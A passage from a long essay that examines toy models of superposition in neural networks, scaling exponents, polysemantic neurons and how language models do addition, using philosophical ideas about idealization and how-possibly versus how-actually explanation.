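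Under strong superposition, the loss comes mainly from interference. When only feature j is active, the output for feature i receives a contribution of Wᵢ · Wⱼ, and the error grows with its square. Geometry limits how small these overlaps can be. Among ν directions of length 1 in m dimensions, where ν is at least m, the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, cannot be below

κ = √((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

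For 1,000 directions, κ² is 0.0190 in 50 dimensions and 0.0090 in 100 dimensions, a drop of slightly more than half. When the directions far outnumber the dimensions, κ² is close to 1/m, which gives an exponent of 1 regardless of how common each feature is.

Not every set of directions can reach this limit. An arrangement in which all the overlaps are equally small can contain at most m(m + 1)/2 directions. In the trained networks, roughly m²/2 of the features, the more common ones, came close to it, and the remainder overlapped more. If α is large, these rarer features can determine the exponent. Liu and colleagues found that the results followed a simple rule:

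αₘ ≈ max{1, 2(α − 1)}

Liu and colleagues observed this rule but did not derive it. It is slightly surprising because a sum of two shrinking terms with fixed coefficients would eventually shrink at the rate of the slower term, whereas this rule gives the faster rate. They suggest that training shifts the error between common and rare features, but they could not predict exactly where the exponent changes. The table shows what the two formulas imply.

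| Steepness of the frequencies, α | Exponent without superposition | Loss left after doubling the width | Exponent with strong superposition | Loss left after doubling the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 87% | 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 71% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 25% |

With 10,240 features, the team also tried feature frequencies that fell exponentially and ones that fell linearly. Under strong superposition, the loss still approximately followed a power law with an exponent near 1. Changing the average number of active features rescaled the loss but did not change the exponent. Their analysis also implied that the ReLU and the biases, which strongly affect the phase diagram, do not affect this exponent.

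This comes much closer to what Batterman and Rice require than the phase diagram does. It identifies a large-scale behaviour, shows that several details do not affect it, and gives a geometrical reason why. It also predicts that the behaviour will break down when α is above about 1.5. It does not use a renormalization group, but according to McKenna's summary of Batterman and Rice, any mathematical technique that removes irrelevant detail is enough.

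### Does the law hold for language models?

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, as a feature. This avoids the problem of the missing list of features, because the vocabulary is a complete list of tokens. The model's last table of weights, the language model head, contains one direction for each token, which the model uses to score that token as the next piece of text. A model may have more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions to represent them in.

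The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly proportional to 1/m. For the loss, the researchers fitted the formula

L = C/m^αₘ + constant

in which the constant depends on the model family and the test data and covers errors that extra width cannot remove, such as real uncertainty about what a writer will say next. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. They also estimated one for Chinchilla, a set of models from DeepMind. Published work gives Chinchilla's loss an exponent of 0.35 with respect to the total number of weights, which grows roughly as m^2.52, and multiplying the two gives 0.88 ± 0.06.

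These exponents clearly favour strong superposition over no superposition. The team found that α is close to 1 for tokens, in line with Zipf's law of word frequencies. If a model stored only its m most common tokens out of 50,000, widening it from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would reduce the loss from ignored tokens by only about 18%. An exponent of 0.91 implies that the same doubling reduces the part of the loss that depends on width by about 47%. The measured exponents are still slightly below 1, each by about twice its stated margin of error.

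The overlaps are weaker evidence than the exponents. Random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so this result doesn't show that training arranged the tokens to limit interference. It does rule out tightly clustered directions, which would overlap much more. In the toy networks, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found that the strongly stored features were much closer to the ideal arrangement than random starting directions were.

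An exponent near 1 could also have another cause. Liu and colleagues cite a model by Song and colleagues in which many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, so the loss falls as 1/m when more of them are averaged. Liu and colleagues think this applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need, which would exclude language models trained on vast amounts of text. A test to distinguish the two explanations would have to change the amount of interference in a language model while keeping its width fixed, and measure the loss.

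The largest gap is that the toy network has no transformer layers. A language model makes errors in processing text as well as in representing tokens. Wider models are usually deeper too, so a curve of loss against width includes the effects of both. Liu and colleagues argue that designers choose widths and depths close to the best balance, so the two sources of error should shrink at similar rates. They had no formula for the processing error, so here they assume that a major difference between the toy network and its target is harmless. They also expect this difference to matter more above 70 billion weights, where developers have mainly added depth, which makes the result least secure for frontier models.

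The way the toy networks reached strong superposition is also a problem. Ordinary weight decay suppressed it, so the researchers had to use a special training rule. Language models have overlapping token directions without that rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss function used to train language models may favour overlap, or that it helps for m²/2 to exceed the number of tokens, where m is the model's width. With 50,000 tokens, a width of 317 is enough. They did not test either explanation.

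So the training rule is relevant to whether a network enters strong superposition, even though many other details are irrelevant to the exponent once it has. The toy model alone cannot establish that a language model belongs to the class. To argue that, Liu and colleagues had to examine the language models' weights, and their argument covers token directions in the last table of weights. The features that interpretability researchers most want to find, such as a tone of voice or an intention to deceive, are in earlier layers.

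### Two meanings of universality

Chughtai and colleagues tested the universality hypothesis in interpretability, which holds that different networks learn similar circuits. A shared scaling exponent does not show whether two networks contain the same circuits. It is universality in the physicist's sense, which may mean that the internals hardly matter.

Networks can have either kind of universality without the other. The Clock and Pizza networks had the same large-scale behaviour, perfect addition, but used different circuits. Conversely, two language models might share a circuit but differ in how their losses fall with size, because other parts of the models largely determine the loss.

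The theory of McCracken and colleagues combines a claim about internals, that they follow a single abstract procedure, with a large-scale regularity that many designs share, the logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies.

A successful universality argument could do only so much for interpretability, because the better the evidence that a detail is irrelevant to a behaviour, the less we can learn about that detail from the behaviour. An engineer who measures the flow of water through a pipe learns nothing about the shape of a water molecule, because molecules of many shapes would produce the same flow. Similarly, if the loss falls as 1/m for almost any distribution of features, a researcher who observes that decline in a frontier model learns very little about which features it contains or what its circuits do with them.

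## Explaining how something could happen and how it does

An account of a network's circuits has to single out one mechanism among several that would produce the same behaviour. A how-possibly explanation describes one way a phenomenon could come about, without claiming that it does come about that way. A how-actually explanation correctly identifies what produces the phenomenon. Reutlinger and colleagues think toy models can supply either kind, and that which kind they supply depends largely on whether the model is backed by a well-confirmed theory.

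### Models with and without a theory behind them

A simple model of the Earth's orbit contains only the Sun and the Earth. It is false of the solar system, but it obeys Newton's laws, which physicists have tested thoroughly for systems of this kind. Reutlinger and colleagues call such a model embedded because it is a model of a well-confirmed framework theory, a body of general laws that scientists use to build models of particular systems. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to add Jupiter, calculate how much difference it makes, and so show that the simple ellipse is approximately right. An embedded toy model gives how-actually understanding if its theory justifies the idealizations and the explanation, read in light of that justification, is at least approximately true.

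An autonomous toy model is not based on any such theory. Schelling's model of segregation is the standard example, because sociology has no equivalent of Newton's laws from which to derive how agents on a grid behave.

Two common defences of idealized models run into trouble with Schelling's model of segregation. Ernan McMullin defends idealizations on the ground that scientists can later replace the false assumptions with better ones. In astronomy the framework theory guides the replacement, but sociologists have no comparable theory to guide them in adding incomes to the grid. The minimalist defence treats each false assumption as a true claim that some factor makes no difference. Schelling's model leaves out income and education, and its agents always know who lives near them, so all three of income, education and people's ignorance of their neighbours would have to be irrelevant to segregation.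 Reutlinger and colleagues see no reason to accept this without further argument. They mention one promising argument, that segregation still appears when modellers vary the rules, but do not adopt it.

Dispositionalism, the remaining defence, treats the model as a true statement about what a system would do if disturbing causes were absent. In a vacuum, a feather falls as fast as a stone. This helps to explain how feathers fall in air because mechanics includes a rule for combining gravity with air resistance. There is no such rule for combining a mild preference for similar neighbours with the effects of rents and incomes. Even if people in Chicago had the disposition that Schelling describes, it might not be what segregated the city.

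This argument covers only some autonomous models, and Reutlinger and colleagues allow that others may give how-actually understanding. They also accept that modellers can make an autonomous model more realistic, but the added detail can make it harder to understand. For example, the sociologist Peter Hedström modelled youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents whose characteristics came from demographic data. Reutlinger and colleagues hold that understanding requires a scientist to grasp the explanation, and they doubt that anyone can grasp a model this complicated, a difficulty that is extreme for language models.

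### What a possible explanation is good for

A how-possibly explanation can refute a claim that something is necessary. Schelling's grid, for example, refutes the belief that only strong racism could segregate a city, and it does not have to resemble any actual city to do so.

Toy models can also lead to better models. In a model of incomes by the physicists Drăgulescu and Yakovenko, two agents chosen at random pool all their money and divide it at random. If they have 30 and 70, and the first receives a fifth of the pool, they end up with 20 and 80. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of incomes similar in shape to those of many real economies. A later version lets agents save part of their money. If both save half, they pool only 50, and the same split leaves them with 25 and 75. According to Reutlinger and colleagues, the later version fits the data more accurately. They add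 a third use, in teaching, where students can practise on a simple model before they attempt a harder one.

None of these uses establishes when a possible explanation has become an actual one. Emily Sullivan argues that outside evidence must connect neural networks used as scientific models to the world, and this condition offers an answer. The justification then rests on what scientists know about a model's target rather than on the theory behind the model. This is useful for interpretability because the field has more ways of examining its targets than it has theory.

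### Whether toy networks are embedded

Reutlinger and colleagues were writing about mathematical models in physics and the social sciences, so applying their distinction to neural networks needs some justification. One could argue that toy networks are embedded, because toy networks and language models both follow exact rules for updating their weights, much as the two-body model and the real solar system both follow Newton's laws. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare the update rule to equations of motion and point out that researchers know it exactly, along with the network's architecture, data and objective.

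An astronomer can use Newton's laws to estimate Jupiter's effect on the Earth's orbit, but a researcher cannot use the update rule to estimate how forty more layers, or a training set of real text, would affect superposition. The comparison therefore fails at the point that matters for Reutlinger and colleagues. The researcher can apply the rule in full by training the larger network, but that produces another network nobody understands. Simon and colleagues attribute this difficulty to complexity rather than opacity.

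Particle physics has a closer parallel. Physicists have a well-confirmed theory of the forces between quarks, but its equations are extremely hard to solve at low energies. The MIT bag model treats a particle such as the proton as a hard sphere in which quarks move freely. The theory inspired this model, and physicists justify it with an informal story that connects the two, but it is not a model of the theory. Reutlinger and colleagues leave open what sort of understanding such models give. The toy model of superposition is similar, but its connecting story is about features nobody has been able to list.

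A better theory might change this, and Simon and colleagues argue that one is emerging. They cite exactly solvable settings, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, progress in explaining the effects of training settings, and behaviours that recur across different networks. They also call present understanding "primitive" and say that theory plays little role in everyday practice. The linear version of the toy model is one of the solvable settings, but it has no superposition.

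Even a mature theory of this kind might not embed the toy networks. Simon and colleagues expect it to describe mainly coarse statistics of learning, and to break down in many small or handcrafted cases. It could explain how loss falls as networks grow and still not explain why a particular neuron responds to two unrelated things. They hope it will support mechanistic interpretability, and compare the two fields to physics and biology.

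Treating both families of toy network as autonomous is safest for now. Each gives a how-possibly explanation of what happens in a language model, and only evidence from language models can make it a how-actually explanation. Researchers have looked for such evidence about polysemantic neurons and about addition, with very different results.

### Rival causes of polysemantic neurons

The toy model of superposition explains polysemantic neurons as the result of having fewer neurons than features. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2023) shows that such neurons can also arise by accident in a network with enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A preliminary report by the same team, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the mechanism in a network much like the toy model of superposition, but with at least as many neurons as features, only one feature active at a time,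 and a penalty on the hidden activations.

Each feature starts with small random weights on every neuron. The penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount, while the benefit of storing the feature makes each weight grow in proportion to its size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear, until a single neuron represents the feature. With m neurons, the probability that two given features start with their largest weights on the same neuron is 1/m. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, the final ReLU removes the interference and the neuron keeps representing both. About half of the pairs that start on the same neuron stay there, so n features should produce about n²/4m polysemantic neurons.

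For 256 features, the formula predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and about four in a layer of 4,096. The team trained networks across this range, and the results closely matched it.

The surviving pairs point in opposite directions. The toy model of superposition also stores rare features this way when it has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. A researcher who finds such a pair in a trained network therefore cannot tell from the pair alone why it is there. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether the finished network ever contains enough information to identify the cause, or whether researchers also need to know what happened during training.

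Widening the layer distinguishes the two causes, provided the features stay the same. Superposition is no longer necessary once the layer has 256 neurons for 256 features. The expected number of accidentally polysemantic neurons halves with each doubling of the width, and falls below one only beyond 16,384 neurons, or 64 for every feature. This test is much less clear in a language model, because nobody knows how many features there are, and a wider model may learn features that a narrower one left out. Polysemantic neurons could therefore persist under either account.

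Another test is to change where training starts. If the sharing of neurons is an accident, a different start should be able to remove it without raising the loss. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that, in small networks, starting from negative biases made the neurons about as specific to single features as the best activation penalty did, with a lower loss. At least some of the sharing in such networks therefore depends on the path that training takes. A similar result in a language model would be good evidence that a shortage of room is not the only cause of sharing there.

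The accidental account also has a weakness. In a comment on the preliminary report, a reader predicted that the effect would shrink greatly, and perhaps disappear, if features sometimes occurred together, because sharing a neuron would then cause errors. The team replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the prediction needed testing.

A third possible cause is that two features have directions at right angles to each other, but each direction lies halfway between two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though each feature has its own dimension and the two do not interfere. The table compares the three causes in their simplest forms.

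| Cause | Does it require more features than dimensions? | Directions of features that share neurons | Effect of widening the layer with the same features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Yes | At least some are not at right angles | No longer needed once every feature can have a dimension |
| Accident of initialization | No | Opposite, in the network that Lecomte and colleagues studied | Falls in proportion to 1/width |
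| Rotation | No | Can all be at right angles | Need not change anything |

More than one of these causes may operate in the same layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. It also points out that a list of what each neuron responds to doesn't show how many features there are or the angles between them. Recovering more features than the layer has dimensions would establish superposition.

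Recovered features are hard to count. A sparse autoencoder can return more directions than a layer has neurons, but only because its designers set the number that high. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues, who built sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

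It is hard even to tell whether a neuron is polysemantic. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the texts that most strongly activated real neurons and random directions, and found coherent patterns about as often for both. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies another source of error. A neuron that responds to river banks and savings banks may seem to represent two unrelated concepts when it is only detecting the word "bank".

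The strongest case for superposition in language models is still Liu and colleagues' argument about token directions. For neurons inside a language model, a shortage of room and accidents of initialization both remain how-possibly explanations.

### Addition in language models

The small networks trained on modular arithmetic showed that a transformer can add by rotation, but not that language models do. There was some reason to doubt that they do, because they learn from text in which sums appear only occasionally, and they do ordinary rather than modular addition.

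In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three openly available models with six to eight billion weights. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

In GPT-J's early activations, Kantamneni and Tegmark found patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, together with a roughly straight line along which the numbers increased. They added a circle with a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base ten, and modelled the activations for a number a as a mixture of nine quantities:

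a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with one circle gives a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so the whole structure is called a generalized helix. In 27 + 35, the circle with period 10 represents the last digits, 7 and 5, and rotation gives 2, the last digit of the sum. On the circle with period 100, 27 and 35 give 62. The numbers 62 and 162 occupy the same place on all four circles, so a model using this representation would need the line, or some other information, to tell them apart.

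To find out whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum and replaced the new number's activations with the helix's approximation of the original number's activations. They measured how much this raised the score of the original answer. For comparison, they repeated the test with the original activations themselves, an approximation using the nine directions along which the activations varied most, and an approximation using a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the largest increase at any layer for four of the six tasks they tried on GPT-J.

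| Task | Real activations | Nine directions of greatest variation | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix recovered most of the effect of the real activations and did better than the other approximations. Removing the helix harmed performance about as much as removing the number's activations entirely. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. For division, multiplication and one other task, the nine directions of greatest variation did better than the helix, which suggests that GPT-J's activations also contain structure the helix misses.

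Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position in the text. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and neurons in later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers modelled the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons with a line and waves of the four periods. Replacing the real inputs with these formulas preserved about 75% of the neurons' performance.

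### How far the small networks' explanation carried over

Like the small networks, the language models have circular representations and a combined representation of a + b. The frequencies differ because their choice was arbitrary in the small networks, whereas text is full of decimal numbers, which makes a period of 10 useful for last digits and a period of 2 useful for telling odd from even.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons use the trigonometric identities for sums, the step that defines the Clock, but they could not isolate that calculation. They treat the helix for a + b as compelling evidence for the Clock in all three models. However, the Pizza networks of Zhong and colleagues also produced scores that depended on a + b, so this evidence does not distinguish the two methods. A better test is whether the signal also depends on a − b. For example, in 27 + 32 the last digits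 are opposite each other on the circle with period 10, so a Pizza would get no signal from that circle, whereas a Clock would work as usual.

Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock could be one of several methods the models use together. The helix for a + b had less influence on the answers of Llama, the most accurate of the three models, than on those of the other two. They suggest this is because Llama's neuron layers have a different design. Models that split numbers into separate digits must do some of the addition differently.

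Other studies describe the process differently. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, also found waves of several frequencies, but they argue that neuron layers mainly estimate the size of the answer while attention layers mainly do the modular part, such as deciding whether the answer is odd or even. In GPT-J, by contrast, attention heads mostly move information and neurons do most of the adding. Kantamneni and Tegmark also cite Nikankin and colleagues, who argue that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb in particular neurons rather than a definite algorithm.

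Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, seems at first to support the second view. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the model through a replacement with more interpretable parts. The replacement has 30 million features and only approximates the original. A review of the paper describes its account of addition as a set of learned shortcuts and "lookup table" features. One of these features becomes active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5.

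A lookup table and a rotation are different algorithms. A table needs an entry for each pair of last digits, while a single rule for rotation covers them all. But the two descriptions may fit the same network. Suppose a neuron adds two waves with period 10:

cos(2π(a − 6)/10) + cos(2π(b − 9)/10)

The total reaches its maximum of 2 only when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9. The next highest value is about 1.81, so a neuron with a threshold of 1.9 would behave exactly like the entry in the table. The neuron's input is a sum of waves of the kind that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's neurons. A neuron later in the rotation method would respond to a + b itself, so it would respond the same way to 6 and 9 as to 7 and 8. Researchers could compare the two accounts by checking how many neurons respond to a single pair of digits and how many respond to every pair with the same sum.

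Differences in method may also explain part of the disagreement. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted smooth waves, while Anthropic's replacement model describes activity using features that are rarely active, which favours separate entries over a continuous curve. Because the studies differ in both method and the language model examined, they do not show whether Claude and GPT-J add in different ways.

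Both teams tested their explanations by intervening in the language model itself. Lindsey and colleagues treat the replacement model as a source of hypotheses. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the replacement model seemed to represent Texas as an intermediate step. The researchers then swapped the representation of Texas for one of California inside Claude, and its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. They describe their cases as "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

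Work on small networks gave researchers the idea of looking for circles in how GPT-J does addition. The evidence that GPT-J uses circles came from replacing and removing its own activations, and from showing that rival approximations worked less well. Those experiments support a how-actually explanation of how GPT-J represents the numbers in a sum below 200. The explanation of how its neurons combine two helices into one is still how-possibly, because no experiment has isolated that step.

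## Removing idealizations or keeping several models

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested an idea from small networks by experimenting on language models. Researchers can also make a toy model more realistic by replacing its false assumptions. They have changed several of the many false assumptions in the toy model of superposition, which are listed in the table of its idealizations. Whether these changes help justify the original model depends on what justifies a false model, and philosophers give two quite different answers.

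### Correcting a model or living with it

Ernan McMullin holds that scientists may introduce a distortion into a model to make a problem manageable, provided that they can later correct the model towards the truth. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* notes that he requires only that this correction be possible in principle, as science progresses.

One of his examples is the hydrogen atom. In 1913, Niels Bohr described it as an electron circling a nucleus that never moves. He ignored relativity, although the electron in the lowest orbit travels at about 0.7% of the speed of light. The model still gave a value close to the measured Rydberg constant, which sets the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen gives off. Arnold Sommerfeld then added relativity. His version predicted small splittings in hydrogen's spectral lines that Bohr's did not, and for slow electrons it gave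 the same results as Bohr's. Luo and Chua think this agreement justifies Bohr's model, because it shows that the results did not depend on leaving relativity out.

Luo and Chua think critics have overstated McMullin's demand. Weisberg takes him to require an eventual return to a complete description, which nobody has of any system. Even Sommerfeld treated the proton as having no internal structure. Luo and Chua argue that a partial correction can justify a model within a limited range of conditions. But successful corrections don't guarantee that the original model was approximately true. Physicists later replaced Bohr's orbits with quantum mechanics, and the philosopher Alisa Bokulich argues that nobody can reach quantum mechanics by correcting Bohr's model.

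The ecologist Richard Levins gave a different reason for accepting false models. He argued that population biologists must trade off generality, realism and precision, because living systems are complex and human abilities are limited. For example, the claim that a population grows by exactly 2% a year is more precise than the claim that it grows by 1% to 3%, but is true of fewer populations. Weisberg's multiple-models idealization, in which a field keeps conflicting models for different purposes, builds on this argument.

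In chemistry, for example, Roald Hoffmann and other theorists have advised using highly idealized "qualitative" models to understand phenomena, even when other models predict more accurately. *Qualitative Theory and Chemical Explanation* (Weisberg, 2004) defends this advice on the ground that more precise models are often less general. Chemists who follow it don't need to correct the qualitative model, because they already have a more accurate one for making predictions.

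Philosophers still argue about the trade-off. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that modellers sometimes cannot vary Levins's three properties independently, so the trade-off cannot be necessary. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* defends Levins against them. *The “Structure” of the “Strategy”* questions how far a trade-off between generality and precision can justify using several models.

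If research on superposition follows McMullin's pattern, later models should contain earlier ones as special cases, as Sommerfeld's contains Bohr's. If it follows Levins's pattern, the models should stay separate, and each should do something that the others cannot.

### Features that occur together

In the basic toy model, each feature occurs independently of the others. This assumption is easy to drop in the smallest case, with two features, one dimension and no bias. Let p be the density of each feature, I the importance of the second compared with the first, and q the probability that both are present. Storing the features as opposites causes errors only when both are present, so the average loss is (1 + I)q/6. Dropping the second feature still costs Ip/3. If I is no greater than 1, opposites are cheaper when

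q/p < 2I/(1 + I)

The ratio q/p is the probability that one feature is present given that the other is. For independent features it equals p, which gives the threshold from the original calculation.

If the second feature has an importance of 0.1, the threshold is about 0.18. Suppose each feature has a density of only 0.01, but half the inputs that contain one also contain the other. Representing them as opposites then gives a loss of 0.0009, while dropping the second feature gives 0.0003. The network does better to drop it, even though both densities are far below the threshold. But two features that never occur together can share a dimension as opposites without adding any loss, however common they are. For equally important features, the shared direction that McGrath found becomes better than opposites when more than 4/7 of the inputs that contain one also contain the other.

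Elhage and colleagues saw similar behaviour in slightly larger networks. They trained a network to store six features in two dimensions. The features came in three pairs, and the two features in each pair always occurred together. When the features were rare, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more common, each pair gradually merged into a single direction.

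In a larger network with two sets of linked features, the directions within each set were nearly at right angles, although the network as a whole used superposition. If language models behave this way, researchers could study a narrow kind of text as if its active features did not overlap. Elhage and colleagues warned that this would not be enough to support safety claims, which must hold for every kind of input.

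Olah and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with two sets of 100 features. Two features were active at a time, both chosen at random from the same set. The connections between features in different sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. We would expect this if features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions.

The conclusion that sparse features share dimensions therefore still holds, but it now depends on how rarely two features occur together. When features are independent, the rarity of each one determines this. The new condition makes the toy model harder to apply to a language model, because a list of a million features contains about 500 billion pairs, while measuring how common each feature is takes only a million measurements.

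### Features that need more than one direction

The equation h = Wx gives every feature a single direction, so the toy model cannot represent a feature that needs two. GPT-J seems to have such features, which Engels and colleagues (2024) call multidimensional. For example, it represents the last digit of a number as a position on a circle, which takes up two dimensions.

When a circle is described in the toy model's terms, as separate features each with its own direction, a network can store those features without error. Suppose a two-dimensional network has to store ten features, one for each last digit, and exactly one is present at a time, always with a strength of 1. Their directions are spaced evenly round a circle, 36 degrees apart. Each direction has a squared length of 5.24, and each output has a bias of −4.24. The output for the correct digit is 5.24 − 4.24 = 1. Before the ReLU,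 the total for the two neighbouring digits is 5.24 × 0.81 − 4.24, or about 0, and the totals for the rest are negative. The ReLU leaves the correct digit at 1 and all the others at 0.

A researcher who treats each digit as a feature would say that this network stores five features per dimension, a clear case of superposition. Another researcher, looking at the same weights but treating the last digit as one two-dimensional feature, would count half a feature per dimension and find no superposition.

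The order of the digits helps to decide between these descriptions. If the ten features are unrelated, all 181,440 possible orders around the circle, ignoring rotations and reflections, work equally well. GPT-J's circle has the digits in numerical order, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not have the same effect. Nothing in the toy model favours numerical order, because its data do not record that 7 comes after 6.

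Sometimes, however, a feature seems to have no direction because researchers are looking for the wrong feature. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Neel Nanda describes a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers could recover the state of each square (black, white or empty) only with a nonlinear method, which suggested that the network did not represent the board with directions. Chris Olah predicted that the network might be using different features. Nanda then found directions for "my colour" and "my opponent's colour", which suit a network that predicts both players' moves.

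The prediction came before the result, so this is good evidence for directions in that network. It also shows why the general assumption is hard to refute. A researcher who fails to find a direction for one feature can always propose another feature.

Networks could in principle represent features without using directions. To store 0.73 and 0.4 in a single number, a network could keep the 7 from 0.73 and put the 4 from 0.4 after it, giving 0.74. Elhage and colleagues show that a smoother version of this method can beat linear compression when both numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They doubt that real networks use it widely.

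Features may still share dimensions. But the number of features per dimension means little until researchers agree on what counts as one feature. The original experiment avoids this problem by assigning each feature its own input.

### Computing as well as storing

The absolute-value experiment showed that a network can compute with overlapping features, but it did not measure how much computation this allows. For storage, Elhage and colleagues borrow a limit from compressed sensing, the mathematical study of how to recover a long list of mostly zeros from a shorter list of measurements. If no more than k of n features are present at once, reliable recovery needs a number of dimensions at least proportional to

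k log(n/k)

If k stays fixed, this limit allows the number of features to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If every feature instead has the same density p, adding features also increases the number present at once. Then k is about pn, and the minimum number of dimensions is proportional to np log(1/p), so the limit on the number of features grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Rare features still need far fewer dimensions. For a given n, the minimum at p = 0.001 is about one thirty-third of the minimum at p = 0.1.

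Computation has its own limits, which Hänni and colleagues and Adler and Shavit both studied in 2024. A counting argument shows why some limit must exist. Suppose a layer receives n features in superposition and has to rearrange them, moving the signal from each feature's direction to the direction of another. There are n! possible rearrangements, and each needs a different set of weights. For a million features, specifying one rearrangement takes about 18.5 million bits. If each weight holds 16 bits, the layer needs at least 1.16 million weights. A square table with that many weights has about 1,075 rows, so a table for 1,000 dimensions is too small to perform every rearrangement.

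By this argument, the number of features that a layer can rearrange arbitrarily grows no faster than the square of its width. Particular rearrangements can be much easier, and leaving every feature in place requires no computation. Even so, the number of features a layer can store is a poor estimate of the number it can use. The claim that networks can compute in superposition still holds, but a language model has to do much more with its features than return them.

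### The weights between features

Elhage and colleagues used the term "solution to superposition" for any method that could list all of a network's features. Olah and colleagues showed that even with a correct list, the weights connecting the features would still mix useful connections with by-products of the features' overlap.

In the toy model, the entries of WᵀW give the strength of the connection between each pair of features. The network only has to return its input, so the useful connections are those from each feature to itself. Five features arranged in a pentagon have 25 connections, of which only five are useful. The other 20, which Olah and colleagues call interference weights, do affect the output, but their effects are noise.

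Their first network had 100 features and 20 dimensions, so it had 10,000 connections. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the useful connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In this simple network, a researcher could find most of the useful connections by looking for large ones.

A language model does not always make it so easy. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model, one feature responds to base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. Some of its interference weights seemed to be as large as its useful ones. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues gave the toy model a harder task. Instead of returning x, the network had to calculate

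y = ReLU(Ax + v)

where A is a table of random connections between features and v is a list of constants. With 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size.

Olah and colleagues consider two ways to separate them. One compares the actual weights with those the network would have if it did not have to compress its features. The other removes each connection in turn and measures how much the loss rises. The two can give different results, and both take a lot of computation, since a model with ten million features has 100 trillion connections to check. In the toy model, the team had some success with measures that need less computation, such as the average size of a connection's effect.

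Subtracting the interference may not be possible, because features can also share useful weights. Suppose a network stores two features as opposites in one dimension and has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, so it isn't the sum of a weight for one feature and a weight for the other.

Olah and colleagues present these results with low confidence, comparing them to a few minutes of discussion at a lab meeting. If the results are right, superposition still occurs in the toy model, but the practical conclusion changes, because researchers with a complete list of features could still misread the circuits that connect them.

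### Making the model easier to solve

Some new models are meant to be easier to analyse rather than more realistic. Elhage and colleagues found most of their arrangements by training networks, because the equations are hard to solve once there are more than a few features. McGrath solved only the smallest case exactly. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis and colleagues (2022) studied a slightly different toy model and treated superposition as a problem of constrained optimisation, which means finding the best use of a limited resource. According to a later update to the comments on Elhage and colleagues' paper, this variant gave Scherlis and colleagues some "analytical traction".

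The resource is capacity, the share of a dimension that each feature receives. Elhage and colleagues had noticed that these shares add up to the number of dimensions when the features are packed efficiently. In a pentagon, for example, five shares of 2/5 make two dimensions. Fred Zhang, a computer scientist who also commented on the paper, offered an explanation based on leverage scores, which measure how much each vector in a set contributes to the space the set spans. The scores always add up to the dimension of that space, and they roughly match the shares when the feature directions are evenly spread.

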